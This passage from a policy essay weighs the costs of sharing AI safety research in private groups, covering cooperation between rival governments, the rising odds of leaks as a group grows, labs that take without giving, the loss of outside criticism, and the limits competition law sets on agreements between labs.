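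Sharing safely is harder for governments that distrust each other, and one answer is to limit the topics they share as well as who sees the work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It finds that two areas may be suitable, which are research on verification (ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement about AI) and shared protocols for safety work. Both have a low leakage share, and verification is of little use unless the other side understands and trusts it. But the topics that are safest to share may leave out much of what researchers need to know to control a powerful model.

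### Keeping a group both useful and discreet

A private group has to grow to be useful, and each new member is another person who might talk. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a given finding within a year, the chance that someone leaks it is 18 per cent in a group of 20 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. In a group of 600, roughly the number of full-time technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, a leak is almost certain. But secrets in AI may not need to last a year. Over four months, the chance for the group of 100 is 28 per cent.

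This favours small circles for the few findings that would help a rival most, and much larger ones for everything else. Even trustworthy members can do harm without meaning to, for instance by mentioning a promising idea to a friend at a lab.

A private group with strict admission would tend to shut out newcomers to AI safety, and in the study of research mice, newcomers gained the most from free access. It may also exclude the labs that most need the findings. If only two of the four labs in the earlier accident example belonged to the group, a new safety method would prevent half as many accidents as it would if all four had it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, which would reduce this problem.

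Members can also take without giving. SEMATECH could check whether a company had paid its 1 per cent, but nobody can easily check whether a lab has reported every jailbreak it knows of. A group could instead require contributions that others can see, such as access to each new model for testing, or staff on loan. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic worked this way, because each could tell whether the other had done what it agreed to do.

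Outside criticism is harder to replace. A private group can become attached to a mistaken idea, as Kantrowitz feared of secret projects, and it may have excluded the people most likely to object. But publishing doesn't guarantee criticism. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and one person did all the coding, but the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check is probably below about 28 per cent. If the field seldom checks published work, a private group that assigned somebody to attack each result might get more criticism than it would by publishing. The group would have to arrange that criticism deliberately, whereas a published paper stays available to any critic who turns up later.

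### Competition law

Competition authorities worry that companies that meet to discuss research will also agree on prices or how much to sell. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model shows why authorities might allow companies to cooperate on research but forbid them to agree on prices or sales. With the invented values used earlier and a β of 0.8, firms that act separately sell 79 units in total at a price of $111. Firms that plan only their research jointly sell 94 units at $96. If they also agree on how much to sell, they do even more research but sell only 76 units, at $114.

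In 1984 the United States partly exempted research consortia from competition law if they registered with the government. SEMATECH was the most prominent consortium to follow. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and technical experts on the scope of their agreement and its legal protections. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they are unsure what the law allows, or if telling one another about a problem could oblige them to report it to a regulator.

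Exchanging jailbreaks or test results is probably easy to defend under competition law, since it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. An agreement between labs to delay powerful models until safety research catches up would be much riskier, because a competition authority could see it as rivals agreeing to hold back supply. Labs that wanted such a delay would probably need a government to exempt the agreement or impose the delay itself.
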